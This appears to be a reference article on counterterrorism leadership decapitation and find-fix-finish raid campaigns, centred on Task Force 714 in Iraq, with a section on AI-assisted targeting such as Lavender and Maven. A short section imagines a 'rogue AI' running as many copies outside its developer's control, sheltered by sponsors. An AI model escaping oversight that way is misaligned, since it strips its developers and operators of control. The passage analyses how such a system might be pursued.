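# Network Targeting and Leadership Decapitation in Counterterrorism

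## What are network targeting and leadership decapitation?

Network targeting and leadership decapitation are two ways of fighting a militant group by removing particular people from it. Leadership decapitation means killing or capturing a group's top leader or leaders. Network targeting is a campaign to remove many members of a hidden group, chosen for their roles in it, using information gained from each removal to find the next target.

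Network targeting and leadership decapitation became prominent in American policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Within days, the director of the CIA gave President George W. Bush a plan for operations against terrorists in 80 countries, according to *No Silver Bullets*, Tankel's introduction to a roundtable on Jenna Jordan's book *Leadership Decapitation* (2019). Raids by special forces followed, and under President Barack Obama drone strikes became the main way to reach targets outside war zones. Scholars dispute how central these manhunts were. Craig Whiteside, a former Army officer who contributed to the same roundtable, points out that the Pentagon's early guidance made attacks on terrorist organizations, from their leaders to their supporters, one of eight strategic objectives.

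A standard example of decapitation is the 1992 capture of Abimael Guzmán, who led Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency in Peru. His capture crippled the group's bid for power, according to Johnston in *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012). An example of network targeting comes from Italy, where the authorities used intelligence from captured leaders of the Red Brigades, a left-wing terrorist group, to dismantle the rest of the organization. Johnston lists this case as a success for decapitation too, and the prisoners were leaders, but the information they gave the police did much of the damage to the group.

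A single arrest can serve either strategy, depending on what the attacker expects to follow from it. Decapitation relies on the loss of the leader to damage the group, while network targeting treats the leader as one loss among many and a source of leads to the rest of the network. *Countering Threat Networks* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016), an American military doctrine publication, treats a leader as often "merely an entry point" to the whole network. It also describes a strategy of fragmentation, which means removing key people or things so that the network breaks into pieces and stops working. American forces pursued such targets through a repeating cycle called find-fix-finish, or F3EAD, which uses captured phones, papers and prisoners to find new targets. In *Killing Terrorist Leaders Is No Silver Bullet*, Clarke (2021) insists on distinguishing the two strategies. He argues that where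 targeted killing worked by itself against al-Qaeda, the United States used it to stop threatened attacks abroad or to take out broad swaths of the network, which he does not count as decapitation.

Researchers also define "leader" differently. Johnston counts only the most powerful figure or figures in a group, because outsiders can rarely tell the lower ranks of a hidden organization apart. Jordan's book also counts other high-ranking leaders, and her database holds 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016 (NDU Press, 2023). In *Article Review 15*, an earlier review of Johnston's work, Jordan (2012) objected that counting only top leaders could bias the results toward success, and that the United States was by then striking many people lower in the ranks. Those people include mid-level operatives, meaning the commanders, financiers, bomb makers and couriers between the top leaders and the rank and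 file. One dataset may therefore count a senior commander's death as decapitation while another omits it.

### What secrecy costs a group

Both strategies target clandestine networks, whose members give up some efficiency to hide their identities and their links to one another. These networks are usually organized into cells. In an intelligence cell, the Joint Chiefs explain, the members may not know each other, and only the cell's leader connects them. Between cells, the group may use a cut-out, an arrangement that keeps an opponent from linking two people directly. Both arrangements limit whom a captured member can identify. Helpers outside this hidden core have ordinary jobs, such as doctor or trucker, that give them cover to move supplies and people. The armed fighters are the most visible part of the network and the easiest to replace.

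A group of ten people illustrates the trade-off between fast communication and secrecy. If nine of them deal only with the tenth, a coordinator, any two members are at most two steps apart, and 1.8 steps on average, so orders travel quickly. But a government that captures the coordinator can learn every other name. If the same ten form a chain, each knowing only the person on either side, one capture exposes at most two others. But a message from one end to the other must travel nine steps, the average distance roughly doubles, to about 3.7, and losing anyone in the middle cuts the group in two.

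Real networks fall somewhere between these extremes. *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* draws on the network behind the Bali bombing and a heroin ring in New York. According to the paper, covert networks generally lack the "small-world" form of many open social networks, in which short paths join tight clusters. Without this form, they can better withstand the capture of their best-connected members.

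Besides slowing messages, the need for secrecy limits what a group can do, because every attack and every phone call makes it more visible. Written rules and records help an organization learn and train newcomers, but they can also give a government what it needs to destroy the group. Leaders of hidden groups therefore have reason to leave their methods unwritten, as Price argues in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012). In *The Terrorist's Dilemma*, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro examines the tradeoff between secrecy and leaders' control over their operatives. According to Social Science Space's *Book Review* (2015), Shapiro finds that secrecy normally keeps such organizations from operating effectively, and he treats al-Qaeda in Afghanistan before 2001 as the exception, since it had a degree of security that later groups could not have.

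Groups make this tradeoff differently. Jordan notes that al-Qaeda in Iraq kept bureaucratic records despite the danger, which could make it more efficient and give it some legitimacy with local people.

### Why removal might work, and why it might fail

Price argues that decapitation can work only if the leader matters to the group's success and is hard to replace. The simplest reason to think a leader meets both conditions is skill. Rohana Wijeweera led the JVP, a communist movement in Sri Lanka, in uprisings that began in 1971 and 1987. Johnston writes that each time the government captured him, his subordinates failed to carry out the operations he had planned, and the JVP soon lost. The same reasoning applies to a bomb maker or a forger if few others in the group can do the work.

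Removing a leader can also deprive a group of coordination. Someone has to choose targets, settle quarrels and move money between cells that do not know each other. Secrecy makes it harder for a successor to take over this work, because nobody has described the organization on paper. Succession is harder still when leaders fear their own followers. Guzmán, by Price's account, was so afraid of a coup that he prepared none of his lieutenants to take command.

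Strikes also frighten the survivors, who must spend time and money on hiding. A likely successor may decide against the job. Johnston suggests that recruits may stay away too, once they see how much the government knows. Informers inside a group often supply the intelligence for a strike, so each success gives the remaining members a reason to distrust one another. Such distrust can be ruinous even without a strike. Abu Nidal, the head of a Palestinian militant group, ordered the murder of 170 followers in a single night because he suspected them of treachery.

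One argument against removal is that groups can regenerate, meaning that they replace lost members and repair broken links. The Joint Chiefs themselves warn that cellular networks do this quickly. Al-Qaeda in Iraq lost its founder, Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, to an American strike in June 2006. His successor was Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, a little-known Iraqi whom Whiteside describes as a bureaucrat with the right credentials. Whiteside argues that the killing led the group to standardize its rules of succession and attach authority to the office instead of the man, which made later losses easier to withstand.

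A second objection is that killing a leader may make him a martyr, which could stiffen resolve, draw recruits and provoke revenge. After the killing of Yahya Ayyash, the chief bomb maker of the Palestinian group Hamas, four bus bombings killed more than fifty people, and Jordan attributes them directly to his death. Johnston doubts that the objection holds in general. He says it depends on the assumptions that the leader was popular, when his own followers may have betrayed him, and that militants are driven more by emotion than by calculation. Jordan answers that a retaliatory attack takes only a few people, and that retaliation can be a calculated way to show that the group can still strike.

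The last objection is that decapitation may decentralize a group, leaving scattered cells with no central leader to remove. The group may also split, and Clarke warns that some of the splinters may be more violent than the parent. Johnston sees little evidence that decapitation decentralizes groups, and adds that scattered cells would struggle to organize large attacks. Jordan finds that a group that was already decentralized when it lost its leader tends to withstand the loss, while one that scatters in response may well be weaker for it.

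Price expects secrecy to make leaders hard to replace, since they keep so much of what they know in their heads. The Joint Chiefs expect secrecy to also limit the damage from losing a leader, because each cell can carry on without knowing the others. Both may be right about the same group, which would then survive but lose much of its ability to act. Whether that counts as a success depends on whether the measure is the group's survival or its ability to act.

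### Four measures of success

Later studies use four measures. The first is whether the group ends. Researchers who follow many groups over time express this as group mortality, the rate at which groups cease to exist. Price applied this measure to 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. The second is whether the government wins. Johnston examines this in counterinsurgency campaigns, and separately examines whether the war ends at all, since a war can also end in a settlement or a rebel victory. The third is how many attacks follow, and some researchers also count the deaths those attacks cause. The fourth is how capable the group remains, which includes the size and kind of attack it can still mount and the money, skill and freedom to move it still has.

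Even the strongest military terms blur the difference between ending a group and disrupting it for a time. The Joint Chiefs define destroying an enemy force as making it ineffective until it reconstitutes itself, and they count a force as defeated when it has lost the means or will to fight, even if the loss is only temporary. Their example of defeat is the battle of Fallujah in late 2004, in which American, Iraqi and British troops deprived the insurgents of the means to fight in that city. The insurgent network could still fight elsewhere in Iraq, and further operations were necessary.

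Whether leadership decapitation counts as a success can depend on the measure used. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group that practiced terrorism, lost its leader to arrest and changed its name to Aleph, and its membership fell by more than 90 percent during the 1990s. The case is a failure if success requires the organization to cease to exist, but probably a success if the measure is what the organization can still do.

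The time limit a study uses has a similar effect. In a 2009 study Jordan asked whether groups survived for more than two years after losing a leader, and concluded that decapitation was ineffective. Price thinks that test is too severe, because the damage may take longer to show. In his own data, about 30 percent of the groups that lost a leader ended within two years, so a two-year limit counts the other 70 percent as failures of decapitation, regardless of what happened to them later. Jordan can fairly reply that if a group collapses ten years after its leader's death, something else may have caused the collapse.

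Counting attacks avoids the deadline but depends on knowing who carried them out. Price points out that 36 percent of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, a standard source, are attributed to unknown groups. Whiteside shows how much this can affect a single case. Jordan's book, using that database, attributes 68 attacks to al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, 5 in 2006 and 41 in 2007. On these figures, attacks fell by more than 90 percent in 2006, and Zarqawi died in the middle of that year. Whiteside's own collection has 1,104 media statements that the movement issued in 2006, over 90 percent of them claiming at least one attack, and Zarqawi's death barely shows in that count. Groups have good reason to inflate their claims, but the American military was close to ceding Anbar province to al-Qaeda in Iraq late that year, which is hard to reconcile with five attacks.

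Some analysts would drop the question of final victory. In the Irregular Warfare Podcast episode *Leadership Targeting and Drones* (2024), the political scientist Asfandyar Mir said that the fighting in counterterrorism is likely to be unending, and advised thinking about how to manage militant groups. By that standard, a campaign succeeds if it keeps a group weak for years, even if the group would recover once the pressure stopped.

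### Rogue AI and its sponsors

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developer and operator, possibly as many copies on many computers. A sponsor is a person, company, criminal group or state that knowingly runs, pays for or shelters a rogue AI. People ask whether the record against hidden human networks applies to rogue AIs and their sponsors because both problems seem to involve an opponent spread over many places, some unknown, that may replace its losses faster than its pursuers can inflict them. Pursuers who found one copy would want to know whether it led to the others, as they would with a captured courier.

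The comparison fits sponsors better than the AI itself, because sponsors are people or organizations with money to move, associates to trust and something to lose. Removing one copy of the AI destroys no skill if every other copy has the same skill, and it can frighten the remaining copies only if they are capable of fear.

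## How does a find-fix-finish campaign work?

A find-fix-finish campaign uses what each raid captures to choose the next target. Task Force 714, the American special operations force that fought al-Qaeda in Iraq, ran the best-known one. When Major General Stanley McChrystal took command in 2003, the task force was hunting former officials of Saddam Hussein's government, whose names and faces the Pentagon had printed on a deck of cards. It had no such list for the insurgency that followed. Shultz (2018), drawing largely on interviews with the task force's commanders, recounts in *The Irreducible Minimum* that the task force first responded by doing more of what it already did well, with little effect.

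In the summer of 2004 Colonel Bennet Sacolick, who led the task force's troops in Iraq, showed McChrystal a slide that read "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze". Liam Collins, a retired colonel who tells the story for West Point's Modern War Institute, says Sacolick's deputy had outlined the same cycle earlier that year. The first three words were an old formula for locating a target and striking it. "Exploit" means getting information from whatever a raid brings back, and "analyze" means working out where that information leads. Some units add a sixth step, "disseminate", which completes the acronym F3EAD.

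### Why the raiding teams sat idle

In April 2004, Task Force 714 carried out only ten operations against the network of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. Its teams were already very good at raids, but between raids they could wait days for intelligence good enough to act on.

Some of that intelligence was probably sitting at headquarters. McChrystal described the problem in *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command*, a public interview published by the Brookings Institution (2013). After a raid, the team put captured phones, computers and papers in a sandbag or garbage bag, attached a note, and sent it to the main base at Baghdad's airport. The bags piled up there. Translators reached some weeks later, and McChrystal suspects they never opened many others. He said one of the bags might have held a map showing where Zarqawi was that day.

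Each of the 14 or 15 outposts had about fifteen raiders and a single intelligence specialist. They could not easily send the material electronically, because their links to headquarters could carry email and phone calls but handled images and long documents poorly. Information moved just as slowly from headquarters to the outposts. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) quotes McChrystal's complaint that the delays gave "enemy targets time to flee".

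Handoffs between organizations also caused delays. One agency found a target, another sent aircraft to watch it, the task force raided it, and yet another unit questioned the prisoners. McChrystal called the gaps between them "blinks", and they led to lost information as well as lost time. For example, a raiding team that knows only an address and a name will not know which notebook in the house is valuable.

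Delay makes leads less useful, because once a prisoner's associates notice that he is missing, they can change their phones and leave the houses he knew. At first the task force needed about two weeks to get from one target to the next one it revealed. By 2006 it could raid three targets in a night, including two it hadn't known about when the night began.

### From a start point to a raid

Finding begins with a start point, such as a person, address, phone or vehicle, that searchers can watch. An informer, an intercepted call or a prisoner may supply one, or a headquarters may nominate a target. Aircraft rarely supply one. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, explains that the most useful airborne sensors see only a narrow patch of ground, so a drone can follow a car but cannot search a city for it. The paper, co-written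 by the task force's former intelligence chief, Michael Flynn, calls the insurgents a "low-contrast" enemy because they looked like the civilians around them and their calls were lost among millions of ordinary ones.

No single kind of source is enough. An intercepted signal can locate a phone without showing who is holding it. Video can follow a man without identifying him, and an informer may know what he intends but not where he is. The task force therefore wanted several sources to agree before it acted. Iraqi troops reportedly captured Zarqawi near Fallujah in 2004 and released him because nobody knew what he looked like.

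Fixing means establishing where the target is now. Task Force 714 did this largely by watching from the air. In 2003 it had one Predator drone and a helicopter with a camera. It later had dozens of aircraft, including six small commercial planes that Special Operations Command had bought, gutted and filled with sensors.

Flynn and his coauthors argue that commanders should mass these aircraft over a few targets instead of giving every unit a fair share. Nobody can predict when a hidden enemy will move, so an aircraft that visits briefly will probably miss the movement. They recommend keeping three aircraft over one set of targets day and night, so that one can watch a house while the others follow the cars that leave it. This leaves fewer aircraft for other units, some of which get none. McChrystal says that when his superiors doubled his video coverage, the force's effectiveness more than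 doubled. He had promised them that result while competing for the aircraft, and he does not say how he measured it. But an interim Pentagon study from 2007, which Flynn and his coauthors cite, also found that massed, persistent coverage was important to the success of special operations.

Analysts watch a place for days to build a pattern of life, a record of who visits, when they come and where they go next. Analysts who had watched one man long enough could recognize him by his walk or the way he parked. They could also follow his visitors to map the meeting places, weapons stores and sources of money that tied the group together, and each new address gave them another starting point for surveillance.

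An early test came in Fallujah in the summer of 2004, when American ground forces could not enter the city without a major fight. The task force had captured a truck carrying weapons and ammunition to Baghdad and traced it back to a house. Analysts watched the house from above until they were convinced that it was a weapons store, and aircraft then bombed it. McChrystal watched anxiously on a screen. Two or three seconds after the blast, the munitions inside began to explode, and they kept exploding for about twenty minutes.

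Fixing fails when the watchers lose the target, sometimes for trivial reasons. Pilots in the United States flew many of the drones, and one turned back mid-operation because bad weather might damage the aircraft, though McChrystal would rather have let it crash. The task force later placed liaison officers beside the pilots to explain what they were looking at and why it mattered.

The finish is the capture or killing of the target. A raid once needed about 120 people, of whom only 20 entered the target and the rest provided security and support. Once overhead video let commanders see the surroundings, they accepted the risk of sending only the 20, so the same force could hit six targets. Flynn and colleagues normally prefer capture to killing because captives can be questioned. Faint and Harris (2012), two Army majors who describe the cycle in *F3EAD*, also count nonviolent actions as finishes,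 such as prosecuting a suspect or disrupting a courier network.

A raid can achieve its aim and still do harm. For *Secret Weapon*, Lamb and Munsing (2011) interviewed officers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. One who had worked in both the raiding teams and ordinary units said that the raiders "broke stuff up" and left the regular troops to deal with the results. Those troops met local people every day and depended on them for information, so a badly judged raid could deprive them of the information needed to start looking for the next target.

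### Why exploitation was the main effort

Flynn and colleagues call exploitation and analysis the main effort because these steps supply the starting points for further raids. Soldiers had long treated the raid itself as the purpose. McChrystal says his command became "80 percent intelligence" and carried out operations to get more intelligence. He thought it better to postpone a raid if nobody would be able to question a prisoner properly.

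A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the reasoning. The average number of new targets that a raid yields is

yield = share of raids that succeed × leads per successful raid × share of leads followed up in time.

A chain of raids can sustain itself only if each raid yields, on average, at least one new actionable target. Suppose that 80 percent of raids succeed, that each success produces three good leads, and that analysts reach a quarter of those leads before they go out of date. Each raid then yields an average of 0.8 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.6 new targets. Ten raids lead to six more, those six lead to about four, and the chain ends after roughly 25 raids in all.

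Better raiding alone cannot sustain this chain, because the yield would rise only to 0.75 even if every raid succeeded. If analysts instead reached half of the leads in time, with raiders no better than before, the yield would be 1.2, and ten raids would lead to twelve, then to about fourteen. Task Force 714 was in a similar position in early 2004, with excellent raiders but bags of unread documents.

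Chance also affects whether a chain of raids continues. Suppose the yield of 1.2 comes from raids that produce two new targets 60 percent of the time and none otherwise. A chain that starts from a single raid will still die out two times in three, because a couple of early failures can end it. If the force begins with ten unconnected raids, the chance that all ten chains die out is below 2 percent. Informers and intercepts therefore remain necessary to start new chains, even when raids generate plenty of leads.

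The task force improved its exploitation partly by expanding its interrogation staff from about a dozen people to more than 100. Interrogators, analysts and linguists worked in teams of two or three. Raiders also sketched where they had found each prisoner and document, so that the interrogators could tell who was important and which phone belonged to whom. According to Lamb and Munsing, some earlier teams in Afghanistan had put the evidence from several sites into one sack, which made such matching difficult.

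Faint and Harris divide exploitation into three levels. The raiders search and question people on the spot, specialists at a base in the country examine what the raiders bring back more carefully, and agencies at home handle the material that needs their expertise. Task Force 714 bought commercial satellite capacity to send files to the National Media Exploitation Center in Washington, whose specialists could comment by video within hours of a capture.

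Analysis turns this material into targets. Someone has to decide whether a number in a prisoner's phone belongs to a bomb maker or a relative, and then whether to pursue the bomb maker now or keep watching. The results must then reach people who can use them. Faint and Harris insist on listing dissemination as a separate step because they think units that take it for granted risk failing to share information with one another.

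Exploitation can also damage the campaign. McChrystal called torture self-defeating. He conceded that it may sometimes make people talk, but he believed it corrupted the force that used it. He also said that many foreign fighters cited the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, as their reason for coming to fight. If he is right, the harm from new recruits drawn by mistreatment can outweigh the value of any leads it produces.

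### Putting the agencies in one room

Many of the people who could intercept a call, trace a payment or read a damaged hard drive did not work for McChrystal, so he used a joint interagency task force to seat them beside the raiders. In Iraq it drew on the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the military's own intelligence agencies. Treasury officials traced funds. Because everyone was in the same building, Flynn and colleagues write, the task force could go from observing a target to acting on it within minutes.

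Information also traveled outward through the daily operations and intelligence briefing, which by 2007 linked thousands of people at up to 72 locations. McChrystal used it to explain the wider fight and left the choice of targets to the teams. He could have radioed the most junior leader on any raid, but he says he never did, because the people on the spot understood the situation better.

Lamb and Munsing admire these teams but describe them as fragile. Raiders wanted to strike as soon as they could, while intelligence officers wanted to protect their sources and keep watching. Some agencies sent their best people, but others sent staff they didn't want. A separate interagency team in Baghdad, which hunted former members of Saddam's party, fell apart because its leaders kept changing, its purpose was unclear, and it lacked authority and resources.

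The teams could also mistake activity for progress. According to Lamb and Munsing, at the end of 2004 the teams measured themselves only by the number of people they had captured or killed, while the cells they hit re-formed. Keith Dear, who has studied leadership targeting, wrote in a comment beneath Faint and Harris's article that because the cycle supplies its own next target, it can keep running even when it is achieving less than its supporters promised.

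### The hunt for Zarqawi

Zarqawi was easier to track than Osama bin Laden because he ran his war in person. *'Sabotage' Part 5*, a book extract in the Washington Examiner, describes him meeting foreign recruits as they entered Iraq and touring the country to encourage his fighters. This made him a more effective leader but gave his pursuers more people and journeys to watch.

A prisoner provided the decisive start point. Interrogators talked to him daily for weeks about his family and his shame at belonging to a group that killed so many innocent Iraqis. McChrystal says nobody threatened or abused the prisoner. He eventually helped them locate Zarqawi's spiritual adviser, and they could then look for Zarqawi by watching the adviser.

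Tracking the network that led to Zarqawi took more than 600 hours of surveillance, or about 25 days of continuous coverage by one aircraft, according to Flynn and colleagues. The airstrike that killed him in June 2006 was a small part of the effort.

The hunt for Zarqawi was much slower than three raids in a night. When the task force wanted to weaken the network as a whole, it could act on each lead immediately. To reach Zarqawi, who hid carefully, it had to leave alone people it could have arrested and accept that his group would keep killing in the meantime. McChrystal concedes that Zarqawi had arguably already achieved his main aim, a civil war between Sunni and Shia Muslims, when his group bombed a mosque in Samarra earlier that year.

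### Can raids outrun replacements?

McChrystal planned to wear down the rest of the network. He wanted to remove mid-level operatives faster than the group could replace them, and to leave it with younger and less experienced substitutes. His force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006.

To see the effect of such an increase, suppose a network has 400 mid-level operatives, gains 60 a month through recruitment and promotion, and loses an average of 0.3 per raid because many raids miss their target or catch someone unimportant.

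| Raids a month | Operatives lost a month | Net change a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.4 | +54.6 | About 1,055 operatives after a year |
| 200 | 60 | 0 | Stays at 400 |
| 300 | 90 | −30 | Gone in about 13 months |

The threshold is 60 ÷ 0.3, or 200 raids a month. Below it, the network keeps growing, even if the force has increased its raids elevenfold, from 18 a month to 199.

The 13-month estimate is too short, mainly because the example treats the 300th operative as being as easy to find as the first. As a network shrinks, there are fewer members to find, and they are probably more careful. If the number of operatives removed per raid instead falls in proportion to the network's size, a raid removes 0.3 operatives when there are 400 and 0.15 when there are 200. At 300 raids a month, the network then shrinks to about 267 operatives and stays there, because the raids remove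 60 a month and the group replaces them.

Recruitment may not hold steady either. If raids anger enough people to raise it from 60 a month to 90, then 300 raids only keep the network at its original size. The example also assumes that no prisoner is released and rejoins, that leads never run out, and that someone knows the network began with 400 operatives. McChrystal's staff kept count of the commanders and managers they had removed, but he told Shultz that there was no "finite target set we could know about", so nobody could say what share of the network they had removed.

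The actual campaign ran far longer than 13 months. Shultz writes that the task force carried out about 300 raids a month from 2006 into 2009, and al-Qaeda in Iraq survived them, though badly weakened.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a novice as a full replacement for a veteran. Admiral William McRaven, McChrystal's deputy and later his successor, described a measure that avoids this problem. The task force tracked how far a bomb-making unit's output fell after a series of raids and how long the unit took to recover, then raided it again.

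### Faster targeting with AI

Even with everyone in one room, people still had to watch the video, read the documents and connect the names. Software can now do part of this work, which speeds up finding and fixing in particular.

Israel used such software in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, based on how closely their data matched that of known militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

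The lead-yield formula suggests why errors like these need not slow a campaign. Suppose software lets analysts follow up every lead in time, but only half of the resulting raids or strikes hit the right target. If each success produces three leads, the yield is 0.5 × 3 × 1 = 1.5, well above what the chain needs to continue. The attackers will not discover their mistakes by running short of targets, so they have to look for them deliberately.

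The United States used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, in the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, although many teams were working at once.

On the first day of the war, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the debate over Maven's role in the strike depends on leaks and opinions.

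Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Its sources also described the inquiry's findings, which Erfan (2026) summarizes under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline is too strong, because the findings include not only overreliance on AI but also flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq during the 2007 surge, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not rule out AI as a cause, because a person can approve a recommendation without having the time or information to check it.

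According to an earlier Bloomberg report, an American analyst noticed in 2019 that a supposed naval site in Minab was really a school. The analyst reportedly recorded this in a program that had no link to the database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes, and the correction never reached the commanders. This account comes at third hand, from an article by the Russian broadcaster RT that E. Pluribus Unum (2026) reposted as *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*. If the account is accurate, this was an older kind of failure, one of dissemination, much like the unread bags in Baghdad, and faster analysis of the same database would not have caught it.

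The American command responsible for the region has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI could catch an error like the one at Minab only if it can read the records where analysts make corrections.

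## What did the raids in Iraq and Afghanistan achieve?

The raids in Iraq probably helped cripple al-Qaeda in Iraq, but so did other changes in the war, and the group returned within a few years as the Islamic State. American forces and their allies raided even more often in Afghanistan, but the Taliban won the war there.

### Raids and violence in Iraq

Violence in Iraq more than doubled while Task Force 714 was increasing its raids from 18 a month to 300. It kept rising until the summer of 2007, then fell by almost 90%. These figures come from Shultz, who measures violence using Pentagon counts of violent incidents.

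| Period | Raids a month | Violent incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | 18 | About 600 |
| Late summer 2006 | 300 | More than 1,400 |
| Summer 2007 | About 300 | Nearly 1,800 |
| End of 2009 | 60 to 90 | Under 200 |

McRaven recalled only two or three raids a night during 2009, when the force had fewer targets and was handing missions to Iraqi troops. American military deaths also fell, from 904 in 2007 to 149 in 2009.

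Shultz argues that the raids broke the group by wearing down its mid-level operatives. The group relied on them more than on its top leader, and they were exposed because they had to travel and communicate. By the end of 2006, the commanders of McChrystal's raiding teams were telling him that the group was "cracking". McChrystal found this counterintuitive because violence was still rising, but prisoners were also saying the group could no longer control territory as it once had. Modern War Institute adds that many fighters began sleeping in suicide vests to avoid capture.

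Shultz interviewed task force commanders in 2014 and 2015. They had seen intercepts and interrogation reports that outsiders had not, so their judgment deserves some weight. But they were assessing their own campaign from memory, and Shultz does not publish their count of removed operatives or their measurements of bomb-making output.

The timing also fits his argument poorly. The force had carried out about 300 raids a month for most of a year before violence peaked. Attrition might take that long to show, as a group loses its experienced members, but several other things changed in Iraq during that year. The incident counts also include attacks by Shiite militias and other Sunni insurgents, so they are a poor measure of what was happening to al-Qaeda in Iraq.

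### The surge and the Awakening

Shultz himself lists three other causes of the decline. One was the surge, a temporary reinforcement of about 30,000 American troops that President Bush announced in January 2007. Another was a new approach to counterinsurgency, in which troops moved out of large fortified bases, patrolled on foot and protected civilians directly. The third was the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgents turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq. It began in Anbar province in late 2006 and spread across much of the country in 2007. American commanders paid its fighters, known as the Sons of Iraq, $300 a month each, and by the end of 2007 there were about 100,000 of them.

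*Testing the Surge* (2012), by Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, is the most detailed attempt to separate these causes. They combined 193,264 military incident reports with interviews of 70 officers who had served in Iraq. In the 38 areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had started work, they compared the trend in violence in the three months before that date with the trend in the three months after.

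They measured violence in each area as a percentage of that area's worst month. On average, it fell by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq appeared and by 5.8 points a month afterward. An area at its peak would take 40 months to become quiet at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one. The surge brigades were in Iraq for only about 17 months, from February 2007 to July 2008.

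The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas. Among the 15 areas where violence was still above half its peak when the Sons of Iraq appeared, it improved in 14. Most of the areas where it did not improve had some special feature, such as a concentration of troops that the Americans could not have repeated across the country. Biddle and his coauthors conclude that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have worked without the other. The surge added less than 15 percent to the troops and police already fighting the insurgents, which was probably too little to win alone.

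The Awakening could not have survived alone either, they argue, because Sunnis had tried to change sides at least four times between 2004 and early 2006 and failed each time. In November 2005, 17 tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council and sent their men to join the police. Al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed a recruiting drive, killing 70 people, and by the end of January it had killed almost half of the elders and the council had disbanded. This was also leadership decapitation, and it worked within weeks because Al-Qaeda in Iraq knew who the elders were and nobody was protecting them. In 2007 a bomb also killed Sheikh Sattar, the founder of the later Awakening, but by then American troops were defending the movement and it carried on.

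Critics have challenged the study on several grounds. Hagan, Kaiser and colleagues, in *Assessing the Synergy Thesis in Iraq* (2013), give more credit to the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr, who ordered his militia to cease fire in August 2007. They note that civilian deaths across Iraq fell by nearly half between August and September. But more than 500 of the August deaths came from one attack on the Yazidi minority in Sinjar, where Sadr had no fighters. Biddle and his coauthors reply that, excluding that attack, deaths fell no faster after the cease-fire than before it.

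Hagan and his coauthors also inspected the graphs for eight areas that supported the study and judged that violence there had been falling before the Sons of Iraq arrived. If those eight no longer counted as support, the supporting share would fall from 63 percent to 42 percent. This is a fair warning about fitting straight lines to uneven data, but they reexamined just the areas that supported the study, so their check could only lower that share.

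Minkov and Tikuisis (2017), in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, call the surge unnecessary. They find that violence had generally peaked before it began and that momentum had shifted in the fall of 2006. That timing would fit Shultz's account, because the raids had just reached 300 a month, but it would fit an explanation based on the Awakening equally well. It is also hard to reconcile with the national totals, which kept rising until mid-2007.

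None of this work measures what the raids contributed. Biddle and colleagues mention in a footnote that some observers credit the targeting of leaders, but they do not test the idea. In the same 2013 exchange, Jon Lindsay and Austin Long, who had both worked in Anbar, object that this dismisses one of the main alternatives to the surge as an explanation. Biddle and his coauthors do not answer this objection. A proper test would compare districts where the task force raided often with similar districts where it rarely did.

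The findings suggest some limits on what the raids could do alone. The task force carried out raids at roughly the same pace nationally throughout 2007, yet violence fell more than twice as fast in an area once the Sons of Iraq were working there. If raids had been enough, the arrival of the Sons of Iraq should have made less difference.

The raids and the Awakening probably strengthened each other. Many of the Sons of Iraq had fought beside al-Qaeda in Iraq and could identify its members, safe houses and bomb workshops, the kind of information that the raiding teams had lacked in 2004. The raids, in turn, may have made it safer to change sides by killing or capturing the men who would have taken revenge.

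### Near defeat and return

In April 2010, American and Iraqi forces killed the group's two top leaders, Abu Ayyub al-Masri and Abu Umar al-Baghdadi. Many observers doubted the news, according to Brookings' *The Terrorist We Keep Killing*, because officials had announced Masri's death more than once. In June, General Ray Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, said that 34 of the group's top 42 leaders had been killed or captured in about 90 days, as MPR News' *US general* (2010) reported. He said the group was trying to rebuild, but he did not expect security to deteriorate as American troops left.

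The group kept carrying out attacks after losing four-fifths of its leaders. On May 10, before it had announced new leaders, it carried out bombings and shootings that killed 119 people. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Assessing AQI's Resilience After April's Leadership Decapitations* (2010) explains that the group by then worked mainly through cells that could act without orders from the top. Within days of the attacks, it named a new head, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who later declared himself caliph.

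The group nevertheless had only about 700 members when American forces left Iraq at the end of 2011, according to *Harbingers of the Caliphate* (Baker, 2016). CIA director John Brennan later gave about the same number without tying it to a particular year, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Director*. Odierno called this condition the "irreducible minimum", meaning that the group could still carry out occasional attacks no matter how hard his forces pressed it.

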